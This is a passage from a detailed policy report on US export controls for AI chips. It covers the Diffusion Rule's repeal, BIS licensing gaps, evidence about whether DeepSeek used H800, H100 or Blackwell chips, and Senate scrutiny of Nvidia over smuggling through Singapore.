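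Committee members Warner, Rounds, Ricketts and Warren did not present R1 as a reason to loosen the controls on China. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, blamed DeepSeek's progress on Biden administration AI policies that he said had "impeded" American leadership, but he was criticizing those policies in general.

### Ricketts, Warren and the AI Diffusion Rule

Members of the Banking Committee disagreed more sharply about sales to other countries. Warren had asked Lutnick to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. In April 2025, Pete Ricketts and six other Republican senators asked him to withdraw it and propose an alternative.

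Senator Roger Wicker and his colleagues called for changes to the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule in a letter, which his office published in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They objected that the rule put only 18 countries in its top tier, while most others, including Israel, faced purchase limits and a cumbersome licensing process. They feared that buyers in those countries would turn to "Communist China's unregulated, cheap substitutes". This resembles Jensen Huang's argument about lost markets, but the senators applied it only to countries outside the rule's most restricted tier. They described China as "already rightly restricted".

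Warren's worry about smuggling applied to some of the same countries. Singapore, for example, could be both a good customer for chips and a place where smugglers diverted them.

Ricketts welcomed the administration's plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and offered to help write a new one (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration's Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS stopped enforcing the rule later that month but did not issue a replacement. At the same time, it issued guidance that amounted to a ban on using or selling certain Huawei AI chips (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*).

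Warren moved some way towards the critics in July, when she and Rounds accepted in a letter that the rule had been too complicated and burdensome, though they wanted parts of it back, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). They wrote that China had proved "a fast follower in algorithmic advances", so America's real advantage was its computing infrastructure, and they worried that foreign subsidies would draw data centres abroad. The letter combined Warren's interest in controls with the concern Rounds had expressed in January for building at home.

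### The gap of 31 May 2026

Without a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether export controls still covered Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. The 2023 rule had covered them, but Feith told the committee that the Biden administration had made this requirement part of the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Nvidia's newer, more powerful Blackwell chips, although its parent in China could not.

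On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales required a licence. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, called it "a rare weekend release". Quartz (2026) reported that a BIS spokesperson said the requirement had been in place since 2023, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump officials denied there had ever been a gap. But another law firm, Baker McKenzie, said BIS acted because companies were asking whether it still enforced the requirement, so exporters had evidently been unsure for some time.

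Any such sales without a licence were illegal if BIS was right, but lawful, much like the H800 sales of 2023, if Feith was. Feith urged the committee to find out what companies had shipped, to whom, and what BIS had told them. Warren and Kim did not think the guidance was enough. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip Loophole*, they called for something "clear and comprehensive".

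Ricketts and his colleagues had objected to the rule's limits on friendly countries but supported its limits on China. By dropping the rule without replacing it, the administration may have weakened the limits they wanted to keep.

In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a replacement of sorts, an interim final rule that, unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres now need a licence to provide significant computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, which closes a route that Feith had told the committee was still open. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion.

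BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule at the same time, as Gayed (2026) told investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Ricketts got the withdrawal he had asked for, and Warren got licence requirements for Singapore. But qualifying American companies are exempt in the five countries as long as exporters report the sales. The exemption does little to keep data centres in the United States, which is what Warren and Rounds had mainly wanted from a new rule.

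## What is known about DeepSeek's chips

Whether R1 exposed a loose rule or weak enforcement depends on whether DeepSeek used H800s or smuggled H100s. A third possibility is that it relied on H20s, which BIS had not yet restricted. DeepSeek has documented its H800s fairly well. The evidence for the other chips comes mostly from officials who gave little proof and from analysts' estimates.

### H800s

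The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts V3's full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so this is about 1,361 hours, or 57 days, for each of the cluster's 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives the widely quoted total of $5.576 million.

R1 needed much less computing time than V3, because DeepSeek started from the V3 base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in the longer version released when *Nature* published it that September, describes a cluster of 512 H800s. The cluster ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself.

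| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | about 101,000 | about $203,000 |
| R1: preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | about 41,000 | about $82,000 |

R1 and R1-Zero together added only about 5% to the computing that V3 had used.

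The $5.6 million is the notional cost of renting chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out the cost of training a model in the R1 series that supplied reasoning examples for V3's final tuning. For R1, DeepSeek first tried its methods on a smaller model using A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. The figure is therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's total spending, and it gives only a minimum for how many chips the company had.

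Some people doubted even the narrow figure. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many as V3. But the models' designs explain most of that difference. The two were trained on similar amounts of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, or weights, for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, about one-eleventh as many.

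A rough calculation also supports DeepSeek's figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have performed roughly 340 trillion operations per second, about a third of the H800's peak at 16-bit precision. That rate is ordinary for a well-run cluster, and DeepSeek did much of the work at 8-bit precision, which is faster. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and arrived at about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

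These checks make the amount of computing believable, but they cannot show which chip was used, because the H100 and H800 have the same processing power. The effort DeepSeek's engineers put into working around slow links between chips is better evidence for the H800, because a company with a large cluster of H100s would have had much less reason to do that work.

### Help from Nvidia's engineers

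In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about records that Nvidia had given his committee. According to the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently. Moolenaar argued that this support let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from H800s and so undermined the bottleneck that export controls were supposed to create.

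It is hard to tell from Moolenaar's letter how much Nvidia's help mattered. He quotes Nvidia's records on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the 2.788 million GPU-hours, but both phrases appear word for word in the V3 report that DeepSeek had published in December 2024. Nvidia's employees may therefore have been repeating DeepSeek's public results, and he names no specific technique they contributed. For the same reason, the records add little independent evidence that V3 was trained on H800s.

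Moolenaar accepted that DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time and that no public record identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia gave it the standard support for a commercial customer. Moolenaar thought this showed why the government could not rely on Nvidia to certify that H200s sold to China would stay out of military hands. Nvidia's support also suggests a limit to any rule based on a chip's specifications, since the seller's engineers can help a customer get more out of a weaker chip.

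### H20s and DeepSeek's total stock

The evidence on H20s is weaker. In January 2025, Moolenaar and the senior Democrat on his committee, Raja Krishnamoorthi, claimed that DeepSeek had made "extensive use" of the H20 and asked the White House to consider restricting it.

DeepSeek's own publications do not support this for its best-known models, V3 and R1. It reported training both on H800s. In an overview of its inference system posted online in March 2025, it reported running them for users on H800s too, with at most 278 machines of eight chips each (2,224 chips) in use at one time on the day it measured. DeepSeek may still have used H20s for research or to generate training data, which these publications do not cover.

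The best-known outside estimate is from SemiAnalysis, which estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips: about 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It also counted 10,000 A100s and put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, far more than the notional cost of renting chips to train V3. SemiAnalysis follows the chip supply chain closely, but it did not publish the evidence behind this split, so outsiders cannot check it.

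Even on these figures, the 30,000 H20s would have equaled only roughly 5,000 H100s for training, since each has about a sixth of an H100's training performance. That is a fifth of the combined training capacity of all the Hopper chips. The H20s would have been much more useful for inference. DeepSeek could have bought all of them legally, because the US government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

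### H100s and the Singapore route

The same estimate includes 10,000 H100s, but Nvidia could never sell that chip to China without a licence. The head of another American AI company had told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, but SemiAnalysis gave that number for all Hopper chips, not H100s alone.

In February 2025, Warren and Hawley cited an American inquiry into whether DeepSeek had bought chips through Singapore. The inquiry does not appear to have produced a public finding. Later in February, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with their servers. A Singaporean minister said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia, but that he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, but the charges did not name the company, so they are evidence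 only of a smuggling route that DeepSeek might have used.

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, the April 2025 report of Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP, went further. The committee later summarised its findings as showing that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". This wording leaves unclear the most important point, whether the chips were restricted when DeepSeek acquired them. By April 2025 the restricted chips included the H800 and the H20, both of which DeepSeek could have bought lawfully earlier.

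In June 2025, a senior American official alleged to Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the export controls. The official would not say whether those attempts had succeeded. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s acquired after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000.

Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia has an interest in that answer and cannot track everything that happens to a chip after a sale. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia was describing the chips used to build V3 and R1 while the official meant every chip DeepSeek had access to, including any it rented abroad. On the public evidence, DeepSeek probably had some H100s, but nobody has shown that it needed them to build R1.

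### Blackwell chips and DeepSeek-V4

American officials and journalists later alleged that DeepSeek was using Blackwell chips, the restricted generation after Hopper, but they published no technical evidence. Will DePue published technical evidence in November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

DePue's method relies on the random numbers that developers put in a new model when they begin training. The pattern of those numbers depends partly on the chip that generates them, including how many processor cores it has. Training alters the numbers but leaves traces of the originals in the finished model. DePue recovered these traces from published models and searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and layout for one that reproduced them.

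Two of the six models that matched Blackwell chips were DeepSeek models, both released in April 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a version with 152. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. Chance alone should produce a match of about 8 sigma in a search of this size. DePue confirmed the V4-Flash result on a physical Blackwell chip, and the method was correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

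Unemployment Labs estimated that V4-Pro took about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips and V4-Flash about 1,000 to 1,500. The uncertainty is wide, with a full range of 750 to 6,000 for V4-Pro. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips. It is reasonable to infer that it also trained the models on them, since a developer would have little reason to start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. The analysis does not establish where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access. Someone may have smuggled them into China. DeepSeek could also have rented them in a foreign data centre, a practice BIS did not restrict until November 2026, or used an overseas subsidiary while exporters were unsure of the rules. Of these possibilities, only smuggling would clearly be a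 failure of enforcement.

The finding also does not bear on R1, which came out fifteen months before V4. V3 matched Hopper, as expected, but the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so it does not answer the question Warren and Hawley raised about R1 in their first letter.

### The committee turns to smuggling

There is much better evidence that smugglers supplied China as a whole. The research group Epoch AI estimated that they brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, a unit that measures chips by their computing power relative to an H100. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden. Even the low figure is many times the number of H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek, so the national total would be about the same whether DeepSeek had received 10,000 smuggled chips or none.

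The Banking Committee focused increasingly on this larger trade. In March 2026, the Justice Department indicted three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, for allegedly conspiring to send China about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Jim Banks and Warren responded on 24 March with a letter to Lutnick, asking that BIS pause and review every active licence for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee, *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider*, 2026).

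The two senators reminded Lutnick that Jensen Huang, while lobbying against restrictions in 2025, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". They argued that if Nvidia could not detect diversion by customers elsewhere, it could hardly police the use of chips it shipped directly to China. This is a fair objection to relying on Nvidia's assurances, including the one about DeepSeek. But an indictment is an allegation, and the senators' request would have halted lawful sales along with suspicious ones.

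By November the main concern was Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company that had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. The Justice Department was reportedly investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang had acknowledged a close personal relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. The New York Times had reported that she was a Chinese intelligence operative. In a letter of 11 November, Warren and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on Nvidia's exports (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

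McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider about three weeks after BIS's 2023 rule blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, and four days after a new Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. The company had almost no money and no customers, but soon won a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Companies could ship chips to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. These facts do not connect Megaspeed to DeepSeek.

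Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the committee on 3 December 2026. Tim Scott opened the hearing by saying that national security "is still being jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Warren accused Huang of having "lied about chip smuggling" and cited reports that Megaspeed's chips had turned up in a data centre project in Shanghai (YubaNet, *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*, 2026).

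According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang conceded to Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." McGuire noted that Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025, the same year he publicly denied that there was any evidence of it.

Huang did not concede that Nvidia was at fault. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. This does not rule out sales to customers Nvidia should have suspected but did not. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and he described new compliance posts and software that Nvidia had developed to detect it.

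Senators pressed Jensen Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he gave no clear number. When Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had sent chips to China, Huang replied that Nvidia had compared the chips in Megaspeed's data centres with its shipping records and found nothing to support the claims. He then admitted that Nvidia was still learning from the press which affiliates existed, so the check cannot have covered all of them. He said Nvidia had reached no conclusions about Blackwell chips in China, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an edited transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026).

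Scott ordered Nvidia to preserve its records on alleged chip diversions to China, its internal export-control reviews and its communications with the Justice Department, and set a deadline of 10 December (Williams and Cirrone (2026), in *Sen Tim Scott orders Nvidia to preserve records in China chip investigation*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Nvidia's records may show whether diverted chips reached DeepSeek. Neither Warren's opening statement nor Jensen Huang's written testimony mentioned DeepSeek.
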